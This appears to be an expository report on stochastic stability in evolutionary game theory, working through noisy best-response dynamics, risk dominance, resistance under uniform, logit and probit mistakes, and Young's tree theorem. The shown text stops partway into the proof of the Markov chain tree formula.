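# Resistance trees and stochastically stable equilibria of noisy best-response dynamics

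## Best-response dynamics and the problem of many equilibria

Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when people in a population adjust to one another by simple rules, without first reasoning their way to an equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and such a population can settle at any of them. Resistance trees are a method for working out where it will spend most of its time once people also make occasional mistakes. The economist H. Peyton Young published the method in 1993. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Wallace and Young (2015) survey the results of this approach for two-action games, bargaining, public goods and play on networks.

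### A game with two equilibria

Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, describes a team of workers who each choose high or low effort, where the lowest effort in the team fixes what everyone produces. With two workers, the payoff to the one who picks the row is:

| | other worker: high | other worker: low |
|---|---|---|
| **high effort** | 5 | 0 |
| **low effort** | 3 | 3 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. The best response to high effort is high, which pays 5 rather than 3, and the best response to low effort is low, which pays 3 rather than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a profile, meaning one action for each player, in which each player's action is a best response to the others'. It is strict if each player has only one best response, so both-high and both-low are strict Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed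 equilibrium, in which each worker chooses high with probability 0.6. This makes the other worker indifferent between high and low (5 × 0.6 = 3), so the equilibrium is not strict. If one worker's probability of choosing high rises slightly above 0.6, the other's only best response is high, and if it falls slightly below, the only best response is low.

Both workers prefer both-high. But high effort is risky because its payoff depends on the other worker, while low effort pays 3 whatever she does. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Talking beforehand might help, but Mailath points out that this is fragile. If low effort paid 4 instead of 3 when the other worker chose high effort, each worker would gain from the other's high effort regardless of her own choice, so she would promise high effort whatever she meant to do.

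### Play as a Markov chain

Suppose the two workers play repeatedly. In each period one of them, chosen at random with equal probability, switches to a best response to the other's current action. The rule that determines who may change actions in the same period is called the revision process. The process has four states, HH, HL, LH and LL, where the first letter shows whether the first worker plays high or low and the second letter shows the same for the second worker. Because the next state depends only on the present one and on chance, the process is a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are the probabilities of moving from each state to each of the others in one period.

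At HH, whichever worker gets to revise is already playing a best response, so nobody moves. The same holds at LL. From HL, the first worker switches to low if picked, and the second switches to high if picked, so the pair moves to LL or HH with probability one half each. LH works the same way.

A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves and within which every state can be reached from every other. Here there are two, {HH} and {LL}, one for each strict equilibrium. Blume (1995) proves in *Population Games* that, in general, a single state forms a recurrent class exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium, each player's current action is her only best response, so no one moves. In any other state, some player has another best response and eventually switches to it.

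Recurrent classes can be larger than one state, however. In the following game from the same paper, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The only strict equilibrium is (D, L), but two players who start at (U, R) never reach it. The row player moves to M, the column player responds with C, the row player returns to U, the column player returns to R, and the cycle repeats. To exclude inescapable cycles like this one, Young worked with weakly acyclic games, where every profile has a sequence of single-player best responses leading to a strict Nash equilibrium. In these games, when one player revises at a time, the strict equilibria are the only recurrent classes.

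A stationary distribution describes the long-run share of time a chain spends in each state. It is a list μ of probabilities that one more period of play leaves unchanged: for every state y, μ(y) equals the sum over all states x of μ(x) times the probability of moving from x to y. For the two workers, any list that puts weight a on HH and 1 − a on LL satisfies this for every a between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many stationary distributions. In general, as Blume notes, each recurrent class has one stationary distribution, and every weighted average of these is also stationary. The game and the revision process therefore don't fully determine how often the workers try hard, which also depends on where they started and, if they started at HL, on a coin flip.

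### What mistakes change

Now let the revising worker slip with a small probability ε and choose the action that is not her best response. Suppose too that the probability is the same however much the slip costs her, an assumption known as uniform mistakes. The transition probabilities become:

| from \ to | HH | HL | LH | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH** | 1 − ε | ε/2 | ε/2 | 0 |
| **HL** | (1 − ε)/2 | ε | 0 | (1 − ε)/2 |
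| **LH** | (1 − ε)/2 | 0 | ε | (1 − ε)/2 |
| **LL** | 0 | ε/2 | ε/2 | 1 − ε |

For any ε strictly between 0 and 1, the workers can get from every state to every other, so the whole state space is one recurrent class. The chain is therefore irreducible and has only one stationary distribution.

An irreducible chain on finitely many states has only one stationary distribution. Any stationary distribution gives every state positive weight, because a zero at one state forces a zero at every state that leads to it, and therefore at all states. Suppose μ and ν are both stationary, and let c be the smallest of the ratios μ(x)/ν(x). Then μ − cν is never negative, equals zero at some state and satisfies the same equations, so by the same argument it is zero everywhere. Hence μ = cν, and because both distributions add up to one, c = 1 and μ = ν.

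Solving the equations for the table gives (1 − ε)/2 for HH and for LL, and ε/2 for each mixed state. With 10 per cent mistakes, the shares are 45, 45, 5 and 5 per cent. As ε falls to zero, they approach one half, one half, zero and zero. This limit corresponds to a = 1/2, whereas every value of a was admissible at ε = 0.

A state is stochastically stable if its long-run share of time has a positive limit as ε goes to zero. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, equivalently defines the stochastically stable states as the smallest set whose combined share of time approaches 100 per cent as ε goes to zero. The definition assumes that these shares converge, which they do here because the probabilities of mistakes shrink like definite powers of ε.

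The order of the two limits matters. Time first runs to infinity at a fixed ε, which erases the effect of the starting point, and then ε goes to zero. For a small positive ε, a population stays at one equilibrium for a very long time, until enough mistakes coincide to tip it into another. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, calls this pattern punctuated equilibrium and gives the example of foot binding in China, a norm that lasted for centuries and almost vanished within a generation.

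### Risk dominance

With two workers, a single mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, so the two equilibria tie. A larger population breaks the tie.

Ten workers meet in random pairs, and the state is the number z who currently choose high effort. One worker at a time revises her choice, responding to the mix of actions among the other nine. High effort is her best response if more than 60 per cent of them choose it, which means at least six. Starting from all-low, it takes six mistakes before the next worker to revise can prefer high effort, while starting from all-high it takes four before the next can prefer low.

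The long-run shares follow from this count exactly. Since z changes by at most one at a time, the traffic from z to z + 1 must balance the traffic from z + 1 back to z in the long run. Blume uses this condition, known as detailed balance, to solve such chains directly. Multiply the ten balance equations together and the factors for how many workers are available to switch cancel out. On the way up, six steps are mistakes and four are best responses. On the way down it is the reverse. What remains is

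μ(all high) / μ(all low) = (ε / (1 − ε))².

With 10 per cent mistakes, all-low is 9² = 81 times as common as all-high, and with 1 per cent it is 99² = 9,801 times as common. At the 1 per cent rate, the population spends about 90 per cent of its time at exactly all-low and most of the rest one mistake away from it. With a hundred workers, the exponent is 20 instead of 2. In both cases the ratio grows without limit as mistakes become rarer, so all-low is the only stochastically stable state, even though everyone prefers all-high.

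The property that decides this is risk dominance, a term John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already introduced. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action pays more on average to a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Here low effort pays 3 on average and high effort pays 2.5, so both-low is risk-dominant. In an asymmetric game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. This test gives the same answer in the workers' game, where the product is 3 × 3 = 9 for both-low and 2 × 2 = 4 for both-high.

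Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved that in symmetric 2×2 games with two symmetric strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected as the probability of mistakes goes to zero, provided the population is large. The result can fail in small populations. In the example above, populations of two and of four both end in a tie. They also found that if both actions have the same worst possible payoff, the equilibrium with the higher payoff for everyone is selected. High effort therefore loses in the team game because low effort has a higher worst possible payoff.

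Team size matters as well as population size. Mailath raises the payoff for joint high effort from 5 to 8. In a team of two, a worker who thinks her partner is equally likely to work hard or slack now expects 4 from working hard and 3 from slacking, so high effort is risk-dominant. In a team of three, both of the others must work hard, so her expected payoff from high effort falls to 2 and low effort is again the easier equilibrium to reach.

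### Adaptive play

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) sets out the original model, called adaptive play. Different people play the same game in each period, one for each role, and they need neither common knowledge of the game nor much rationality. Each player looks at a random sample of k of the last m plays, uses the frequencies in it to forecast what the others will do, and chooses a best reply to that forecast. With a small probability ε, she picks an action at random instead. The state is the record of the last m plays, so the process is still a finite Markov chain, though one with many more states.

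In this model, a convention is a record in which the same strict equilibrium appears m times in a row. Every possible sample then shows only that equilibrium, so players who don't make mistakes keep playing it.

Sampling has to be partial for conventions to form. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010), a student essay on Young's model, shows why with a game in which two players each decide whether to yield, and both get nothing if they make the same choice. If both players study the entire record, and it contains only failures in which they matched, they form the same belief, make the same choice and keep failing forever. One of the payoffs is the square root of 2, which rules out a tie that could let them choose differently. Random partial samples let the players see different parts of the record. Young showed that in weakly acyclic games, if the samples are a small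 enough part of the record, play without mistakes reaches a convention with probability 1. From any record, the probability of reaching a convention within M periods is at least some fixed p > 0, so the probability of not having reached one after rM periods is at most (1 − p)^r.

As before, mistakes can move play from one convention to another. Suppose players in the effort game sample four past plays from a much longer record. Two mistaken choices of low effort can fill half of a player's sample and make low effort her best reply, which is enough to start a move away from the high-effort convention. Leaving the low-effort convention takes three mistakes. Young found that in 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium can be stochastically stable, or either one if they tie on risk dominance. The result does not carry over to larger games.

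It is also sensitive to a small change in how players sample. In 1995 Sjaak Hurkens let players draw their samples with replacement, so that one mistake can appear several times in the same sample. A single mistake can then move play away from either convention in a stag hunt, and, as Bokrantz explains, both conventions are stochastically stable.

### Where the method came from

The idea that a population can gradually reach equilibrium is as old as Nash equilibrium. Blume quotes a passage from John Nash's doctoral thesis in which players do not need to know the whole game and only gather evidence on how well each strategy does. The mathematics came from Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell's work on dynamical systems under small random disturbances, especially the rare large deviations that move a system from one stable state to another.

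Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, introduced that theory to the study of evolution in games and defined stochastic stability. Biologists had a standard concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, for a strategy that can repel a small group of mutants once it is common. This concept describes recovery from one disturbance at a time. Foster and Young showed that when shocks never stop, the states that last in the long run can differ from the evolutionarily stable ones.

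Their shocks hit the population as a whole. Three years later, two papers published back to back in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* placed the noise in individuals' choices. Mailath and colleagues concentrated on symmetric 2×2 games. Young, who had circulated a version of the second paper in 1991, proved a general theorem about Markov chains with small perturbations. The theorem lets us find the stochastically stable states by comparing trees of transitions, where each transition is weighted by its resistance, the power of ε at which its probability shrinks.

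## Regular perturbations, resistance and the noise parameter

In the two workers' chain, each mistaken transition has probability ε/2, a constant times the first power of ε. Young proved his theorem for finite Markov chains in which every transition probability behaves like a constant times some power of ε, whatever game or learning rule produces the chain. Such a family of chains is called a regular perturbation.

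### The three conditions

Write P0(x, y) for the probability that the unperturbed process moves from state x to state y in one period, and Pε(x, y) for the same probability when players make mistakes. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*, restate Young's definition. The chains Pε, one for each ε between 0 and some upper bound, are a regular perturbation of P0 if they satisfy three conditions:

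- Irreducibility and aperiodicity: each Pε is irreducible and aperiodic.
- Convergence: Pε(x, y) approaches P0(x, y) as ε goes to zero, for every x and y.
- Definite powers: if Pε(x, y) is positive for some ε, there is a number r(x, y) ≥ 0 such that Pε(x, y) / ε^r(x, y) has a limit strictly between zero and infinity.

The number r(x, y) is the resistance of the transition from x to y.

Irreducibility gives each chain a single stationary distribution, so it is clear which distributions to take the limit of. Aperiodicity means that the possible return times to a state have no common divisor greater than one. A chain that swaps between two states every period is not aperiodic. It spends half its time in each state, but an observer who knows where it started can tell which state it is in at any later date. In an aperiodic chain, the effect of the starting state fades over time, so the stationary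 distribution gives the probability of each state at a distant date as well as the long-run share of time spent there. The chain is automatically aperiodic when one player revises at a time and may keep her action.

The stationary distribution με of the noisy chain solves μεPε = με. Since Pε converges to P0, the transition matrix of the best-response process, as ε goes to zero, any limit of με is stationary for P0. A state outside the recurrent classes of P0 therefore can't be stochastically stable. In the limit, the mistakes determine only how the chain divides its time among the recurrent classes.

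The definite-powers condition makes rare events comparable. Only one value of r can work for a given transition, because a smaller exponent would send the ratio to zero and a larger one to infinity. By convention, an impossible transition has infinite resistance. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) concludes that a transition has zero resistance exactly when the unperturbed process can make it, and that the noisy chain is irreducible exactly when a path of finite resistance leads from every state to every other. Both are easy to check on a diagram of states and arrows, without solving any equations.

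Resistance does not depend on constant factors in the transition probabilities, but when equilibria tie, these factors still affect their limiting shares. Suppose the two workers slip with probability 3ε at both-low and ε at both-high. Leaving either equilibrium still has resistance 1, and both are still stochastically stable, but the limiting shares are now three quarters at both-high and one quarter at both-low. Wicks and Greenwald (2012), in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions*, work with transition probabilities of the form ε^r times a continuous, strictly positive function of ε, where r is an integer. Their algorithm computes the limiting shares as well as the set of stable states.

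### Probabilities that keep changing order

Even if a chain is irreducible and aperiodic for every ε > 0 and its transition probabilities converge as ε goes to zero, its stationary distribution may not converge. Suppose a chain has two states, x and y, and ε takes the values 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, .... The chain moves from x to y with probability ε^1.5, and from y to x with probability ε when ε has an even number of decimal places and ε² when it has an odd number. Both probabilities go to zero, so the limiting chain never moves. But as ε shrinks, the stationary distribution alternates between putting most of its weight on x and most of it on y, so it has no limit.

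The long-run odds of x against y equal the probability of leaving y divided by the probability of leaving x. When ε has four decimal places (ε = 0.0001), the odds are 100 to 1 and the process spends 99 per cent of its time in x. With five places it spends 0.3 per cent of its time there, and with six, 99.9 per cent. As ε goes to zero, the shares do not converge, and neither state's share stays bounded away from zero.

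Making the probabilities continuous in ε doesn't guarantee that the stationary distribution converges as ε falls to 0. In *Stable states of Perturbed Markov Chains*, Betz and Le Roux (2015) give an example in which the chain leaves x with probability ε² and leaves y with probability ε^(2 + cos(1/ε)). As ε falls, the cosine oscillates between −1 and 1, so the stationary odds of x to y oscillate between 1/ε and ε.

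Young's condition excludes such chains, but it also excludes some harmless ones. Betz and Le Roux replace it with a weaker condition, which requires that, for any two products of transition probabilities between distinct states, one product is at most a constant multiple of the other when ε is small. The condition must cover products because the long-run shares depend on whole sequences of transitions, and two sequences can be impossible to rank even when all their individual steps can be ranked.

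Betz and Le Roux prove that, under this requirement, at least one state keeps a share of time bounded away from zero as ε goes to zero. They also show that the requirement is nearly necessary, because given two products that can't be ranked, one can build a chain from the same probabilities that has no stable state. Their theorem covers a chain in which the odds of x against y are 2 + cos(1/ε) to 2 − cos(1/ε), so the share of x oscillates between one quarter and three quarters as ε goes to zero. They count both states as stable because neither share approaches zero, although neither has a limit, which the usual definition requires.

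### Adding along a path, minimising across paths

The two workers can move from both-high to both-low through HL. The second worker slips, with probability ε/2, and then the first worker best-responds, with probability (1 − ε)/2. The path has probability ε(1 − ε)/4, which is of order ε. Probabilities multiply along a path, so if two transitions have probabilities close to c₁ε^r₁ and c₂ε^r₂, the probability of making one and then the other is close to c₁c₂ε^(r₁ + r₂). The resistance of a path is therefore the sum of the resistances of its steps.

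Exponents also add within a single period if several players act independently. Suppose each worker revises with probability one half, independently of the other. They can then jump from HH to LL in one period if both revise and slip, which has probability (ε/2)² and resistance 2. The path through HL has lower total resistance.

In the model of *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), players hold beliefs about one another's play and test them. A player whose belief fails the test replaces it, which adds nothing to the resistance. Each player who replaces a belief that passed adds an amount that depends on the payoff she expects and need not be a whole number. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) takes as its test case a learning rule in which a contented player tries a different action with probability of order ε^c. She then accepts the resulting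 payoff u, on a scale from 0 to 1, as her new standard with probability ε^(b(1 − u)). Together the two events add c + b(1 − u) to the resistance.

When a transition can happen in more than one way, the probabilities of the different ways add instead of multiplying. Let r₁ be smaller than r₂. Then

(c₁ε^r₁ + c₂ε^r₂) / ε^r₁ = c₁ + c₂ε^(r₂ − r₁),

and the last term vanishes as ε goes to zero. The least resistant way fixes the resistance, and the others drop out.

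For example, suppose each worker revises with probability one half and the state moves from HL to LL. The first worker must revise and best-respond. The second must stay at low effort, either by not revising or by revising and making a mistake. Not revising requires no mistake, so the transition has zero resistance.

If both workers had to revise in every period, only the slip would remain, and the resistance would be 1. The unperturbed process would also gain a third recurrent class, {HL, LH}. From HL, each worker would best-respond to the other's last action, which would take them to LH, and in the next period they would swap back. The definition allows this cycle because it requires only the noisy chains to be aperiodic.

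The same reasoning extends from single transitions to paths of many steps. A path that visits a state twice contains a loop, and because resistances are never negative, removing the loop never increases the path's total resistance. This leaves finitely many paths to compare between two states, and the smallest total resistance among them is the resistance of getting from one state to the other.

### Why the state space has to be finite

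This reasoning used finiteness more than once. An irreducible chain on a finite set always has a stationary distribution, but one on an infinite set may not. For example, someone who steps left or right along the integers with equal probability can reach every integer, but the long-run fraction of time she spends at each one is zero.

The rule about the least resistant way can also fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a process can jump from x to each of the states k = 1, 2, 3, … with probability ε²exp(−εk). For each fixed k the jump has resistance 2, but the probabilities add up to roughly ε, so leaving x has resistance 1. This can't happen with finitely many targets, because a sum of finitely many terms of order ε² is also of order ε².

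Newton, in *Stochastic stability on general state spaces*, shows that putting the states on a fine grid can change which of them are stochastically stable. In one of his models, each person contributes an amount of money. If enough people contribute at least 1, everyone's contribution moves halfway toward 1 in the next period. Otherwise it moves halfway toward 0. Each person picks a new amount at random with a probability of order ε.

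Suppose a group has ten people and a threshold of three. If contributions are restricted to a grid, they soon reach exactly 1. Overturning that state takes eight people changing at nearly the same time, while reaching it from zero takes only three, so full contribution is stochastically stable. If contributions can be any real number, a person who starts below 1 approaches it but never reaches it. The group can then be almost exactly at 1 with only three members at or above it, and one of those three can bring everyone's contributions down by choosing a lower amount. Newton finds that zero contribution is the only stochastically stable state in this case.

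Newton also gives conditions under which the results for finite state spaces carry over to models with finitely many rest points. These conditions, which include continuity of the error distributions and of players' responses, ensure that the probability of passing from the neighbourhood of one rest point to another has a single order in ε, regardless of how the process approached the first. He notes that many common economic models meet these conditions.

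The state must also contain everything that players respond to. In adaptive play, a fixed-length record of past play is enough. If payoffs depend on an ever-growing history, a finite set of states is not enough. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) notes that it is unclear how to apply resistance trees to history-dependent games in general.

### Uniform mistakes

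Under uniform mistakes, a player with several wrong actions might spread the probability ε evenly over them. This changes each probability only by a constant factor, so her revision has resistance 0 if she moves to a best response and 1 otherwise. If several players revise at once, the resistance is the number of them who choose something other than a best response. The resistance of a path is the total number of mistakes along it. The six mistakes up and four mistakes down in the population of ten workers were resistances in this sense.

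Constant-factor differences in error probabilities don't affect resistance. If one worker errs with probability ε and another with probability 5ε, a mistake by either adds one to the resistance. But if a third worker errs with probability ε², each of her mistakes adds two. Calling mistakes "uniform" therefore implicitly assumes that everyone's mistakes become rare at comparable speeds.

This report counts every action with the highest payoff as a best response, so switching between two of them has zero resistance. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, instead lets an indifferent player switch only by mistake, with resistance 1, but remarks that none of his results would change if she switched with a fixed positive probability.

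### The logit rule

In log-linear learning, one player at a time revises her action, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff). The precision β measures how closely she follows her payoffs. At β = 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity her choice approaches a best response.

Let u(a) be her payoff from action a, given what the others are doing. The rule is

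probability of a = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)),

where the sum runs over all her actions b. Let u* be the highest payoff she could get, and let ℓ(a) = u* − u(a) be what she loses by choosing a instead of a best response. Divide the numerator and the denominator by exp(βu*):

probability of a = exp(−βℓ(a)) / Σ exp(−βℓ(b)).

Now set ε = exp(−β). Since exp(−βℓ) is the same as (exp(−β))^ℓ, this becomes

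probability of a = ε^ℓ(a) / Σ ε^ℓ(b).

As ε goes to zero, the denominator approaches m, the number of best responses, because each best response has zero loss and contributes 1, while every other term vanishes. The probability of a divided by ε^ℓ(a) therefore approaches 1/m, or 1/(nm) after including the 1/n chance that this player is the one who revises. That limit is positive and finite, so the resistance is ℓ(a), the payoff lost by playing a instead of a best response.

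The other conditions also hold. Every action always has positive probability, so the chain can reach any state, and a reviser may repeat her action, so the chain is aperiodic. In the limit, she picks among her best responses with equal probability. Brown and colleagues use this substitution to treat log-linear learning as a regular perturbation of a best-response process, as does *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019).

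When β = 2, a player with two actions whose payoffs differ by 1 chooses the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. The approximation ε^1 = e^(−2) gives 0.135, which is about 13.5 per cent too high. The exact value is the approximation divided by 1 + ε, so the relative error is ε, which goes to zero as β grows. At β = 5 both numbers round to 0.0067.

The loss is measured from the best-response payoff, which may be higher than the player's current payoff. Suppose a player's three actions give payoffs of 5, 4 and 1, and she is playing the third. Switching to the second raises her payoff by 3 but has resistance 1, because 4 is 1 less than the best available payoff. In a variant, binary log-linear learning, the revising player compares her current action with only one alternative. The same switch then has zero resistance, because 4 is the higher of the two payoffs she compares.

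*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies players who value an uncertain payoff R at (1/b) log E[exp(bR)], where E is the expected value. A positive b gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative b to bad ones. As b approaches 0, this value approaches the ordinary expected payoff.

For example, suppose a worker meets a random partner from a population in which half choose high effort. Low effort is worth 3 to her whatever b is. With b = 0, high effort is worth 2.5, so choosing it has resistance 0.5 under the logit rule. With b = −1, high effort is worth about 0.7 and the resistance rises to 2.3. With b = 1, high effort is worth 4.3 and becomes the best response, so choosing low effort is now the mistake and has resistance 1.3.

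Brown and colleagues' model shows how the least resistant way works under the logit rule. In each period an outsider picks k of the n players at random, where k is at least 1 and less than n, and adds 1 to what each of them would get from action y. Suppose a player would normally lose 2 by switching from x to y. If the outsider has picked her, she loses only 1. The probability of the switch is close to

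(1/n) × [(k/n)ε + ((n − k)/n)ε²],

so its resistance is 1. The number k affects only the constant. An outsider who reaches one player per period lowers this resistance by as much as one who reaches nearly all of them.

### Other ways to write the noise parameter

The noise parameter ε can be exp(−cβ) for any constant c > 0, not only exp(−β). A mistake that loses ℓ still has probability close to exp(−βℓ), which now equals ε^(ℓ/c), so every resistance is divided by c. With c = 2, losses of 2 and 3 have resistances of 1 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 3. Sums of resistances are also divided by c, so a path or tree with lower total resistance than another still has lower total resistance, and the stochastically stable states are the same.

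Multiplying all payoffs by a constant at a fixed β multiplies every logit resistance by that constant, without changing the ranking. Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change the resistances, because they depend only on payoff differences.

Many papers use a temperature T = 1/β instead, a name that comes from physics. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* divides payoffs by the temperature inside the exponential, and *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (2014) accordingly sets ε = exp(−1/T). High temperature means nearly random choice, and low temperature means nearly perfect best response. For a player with two actions, the parameters compare as follows:

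| β | T | ε = exp(−β) | chance of a mistake that costs 1 | chance of a mistake that costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 |

The temperature T can't replace ε in the definition, because a mistake has probability close to exp(−ℓ/T), and the ratio exp(−ℓ/T) / T^r goes to zero with T for every r. Two parameters are interchangeable only if one behaves like a positive power of the other.

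### Normally distributed payoff shocks

The logit rule also describes a player who always picks the action that looks best to her when a random shock with a double exponential distribution disturbs each payoff. Normally distributed shocks give the probit rule instead.

Let each shock be independent with variance σ², and consider an action that pays d less than its only alternative. The player chooses it if the difference between the two shocks exceeds d. That difference is normal with variance 2σ², so the probability is Φ(−d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For large z, Φ(−z) is close to exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). Substituting z = d/(σ√2) gives

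probability ≈ (σ / (d√π)) × exp(−d²/(4σ²)).

With ε = exp(−1/σ²), the exponential factor becomes ε^(d²/4). The exponent grows with the square of the loss, so a mistake that costs twice as much has four times the resistance, where the logit rule would only double it. The resistances of leaving the two equilibria of the workers' game are then:

| | uniform mistakes | logit | probit |
|---|---|---|---|
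| **leaving both-high (loss of 2)** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **leaving both-low (loss of 3)** | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |

The tie under uniform mistakes disappears under the other two rules, where both-low is harder to leave.

Strictly speaking, though, the probit entries are not resistances in Young's sense. The factor σ/(d√π) in front of the exponential goes to zero with σ, so the ratio of the probability to ε^(d²/4) also goes to zero. The ratio to any higher power of ε goes to infinity, because the extra power of ε shrinks much faster than σ does. No exponent gives a positive, finite limit, so the definite-powers condition fails. The factor vanishes very slowly. For a loss of 2, the first ratio falls from 0.12 to 0.046 while ε falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁶.

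### Exponential rates and what they miss

Sandholm covers all three kinds of noise with a weaker condition. He writes the noise level as η, which goes to zero, and defines the cost of a mistake that loses d as

c(d) = −lim η log(probability of the mistake).

This limit must exist, and the resistance of a switch must be zero if the switch raises the payoff, positive if it lowers the payoff, and must not fall as the loss grows. For uniform mistakes with η = −1/log ε, a switch that loses d has resistance 1. Its resistance is d under the logit rule with η = 1/β, and d²/4 under the probit rule with η = σ².

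The slow factor in the probit formula no longer affects the limit, because η times its logarithm goes to zero even though the logarithm itself goes to minus infinity. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, the probability of selecting a particular player to revise drops out in the same way. Costs still add along paths, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Every regular perturbation also satisfies the weaker condition, with costs equal to its resistances. If a probability is close to Cε^r and η = −1/log ε, then −η log(Cε^r) equals r − η log C, which approaches r.

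With more than two actions, the probit resistance of a bad action depends on how many actions are better. If one action is better by d, the most likely combination of shocks that leads to the bad action being chosen raises its payoff by d/2 and lowers the better action's payoff by d/2. The resistance is half the sum of the squared shocks, ½ × (d²/4 + d²/4) = d²/4. If two actions are each better by d, the most likely combination raises the bad action's payoff by 2d/3 and lowers each of the others by d/3, so the resistance is d²/3. Under the logit rule, adding a second best response changes only the constant factor in the choice probability, not the resistance.

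Under the weaker condition, resistances alone may not determine which of several tied states are stochastically stable. An exponential rate fixes a probability only up to factors that vanish or grow more slowly than any power of ε, and these factors can decide a tie. Suppose a two-state chain leaves x with probability ε and leaves y with probability ε log(1/ε). Both transitions have resistance 1, but the chain spends 82 per cent of its time in x at ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent at ε = 10^(−8). This share approaches 100 per cent as ε goes to 0, so only x is stochastically stable. If both probabilities had been constants times ε, both states would have kept a positive share.

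Normal shocks produce such cases naturally. Suppose that leaving one equilibrium takes a single mistake that lowers the player's payoff by 2, and leaving another takes four mistakes that each lower the player's payoff by 1. The resistances are equal, since 2²/4 = 1 and 4 × 1²/4 = 1. But the probability of each mistake also includes a factor of σ, so the single mistake has probability of order σε and the four together have probability of order σ⁴ε. As σ goes to 0, the share of time spent in the equilibrium that takes four mistakes to leave goes to 1.

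Comparing resistances can therefore rule out a state that does strictly worse than another, but it can't establish that every tied state is stable. For the probit rule in two-action games with one reviser at a time, any product of the transition probabilities behaves like a constant times a power of σ times a power of ε. Two expressions of that form can always be ranked, which meets Betz and Le Roux's requirement, so their theorem determines which of the tied states are stable.

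## Young's tree theorem and its proof

In the population of ten workers, leaving all-low took six mistakes and leaving all-high took four, and comparing those two numbers was enough to find the stochastically stable state. With three or more equilibria, the process can move from each one to several others, which may themselves be easy or hard to leave. Young's theorem accounts for this by adding up resistances over trees.

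### The statement

The theorem uses a directed graph with a point for each state and an edge for each possible transition, labelled with its resistance. A tree rooted at x is a set of edges in which every state other than x has exactly one outgoing edge and a unique path to x. Its resistance is the sum of the resistances of its edges. The stochastic potential of x, γ(x), is the smallest resistance of any tree rooted at x.

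The theorem applies to every regular perturbation and has two parts:

- As ε goes to zero, the stationary distribution of the noisy chain converges to a stationary distribution of the unperturbed process.
- The stochastically stable states are exactly those with the lowest stochastic potential.

*Stochastic Stability in Schelling's Segregation Model with Markovian Asynchronous Update* (2018) states the second part in this form, using trees that connect all the states. Young compared trees that connect only the recurrent classes, as does *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*. In that version, the resistance of an edge from one class to another is the lowest resistance of any path from the first to the second, and the stochastically stable states are those in the classes with the lowest stochastic potential. Both versions select the same states, but there are far fewer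 trees on the classes. The proof below starts with all the states and then removes those it doesn't need.

### The Markov chain tree formula

The starting point is an exact formula for the stationary distribution of any irreducible Markov chain on finitely many states, whether or not any of its probabilities are small. For each tree rooted at x, multiply the transition probabilities along its edges. Let w(x) be the sum of these products over all trees rooted at x. Then

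μ(x) = w(x) / Σ w(y),

where the sum runs over all states y. A state has a large weight if the chain moves toward it easily from everywhere else. The probabilities of leaving x do not appear in w(x), because the root has no outgoing edge, but they do appear in the weights of the other states.

With two states, each root has only one tree, the single edge that leads to it. So w(x) = P(y, x) and w(y) = P(x, y), which gives

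μ(x) = P(y, x) / (P(x, y) + P(y, x)).

This is correct, because it makes μ(x)P(x, y) equal to μ(y)P(y, x), so the chain moves from x to y as often as it moves back. Betz and Le Roux (2014), in *Multi-scale metastable dynamics and the asymptotic stationary distribution of perturbed Markov chains*, use a chain that leaves x with probability ε^α and leaves y with probability ε^β. The share of time in x is then

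ε^β / (ε^α + ε^β) = 1 / (1 + ε^(α − β)).

As ε goes to zero, this share goes to 1 if x has the higher exit resistance (α > β), to 0 if y does, and stays at one half if the two are equal.

With three states, each root has three possible trees:

w(x) = P(y, x)P(z, x) + P(y, z)P(z, x) + P(z, y)P(y, x).

In the first tree, y and z both lead directly to x. In the second, y leads to x through z, and in the third, z leads to x through y.

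Stephan (2019), in *Combinatorial considerations on the invariant measure of a stochastic matrix*, gives a short proof for any number of states. In the long run, departures from x must be as frequent as arrivals, so the weights have to satisfy

Σ w(x)P(x, y) = Σ w(y)P(y, x),

where both sums run over the states y other than x.

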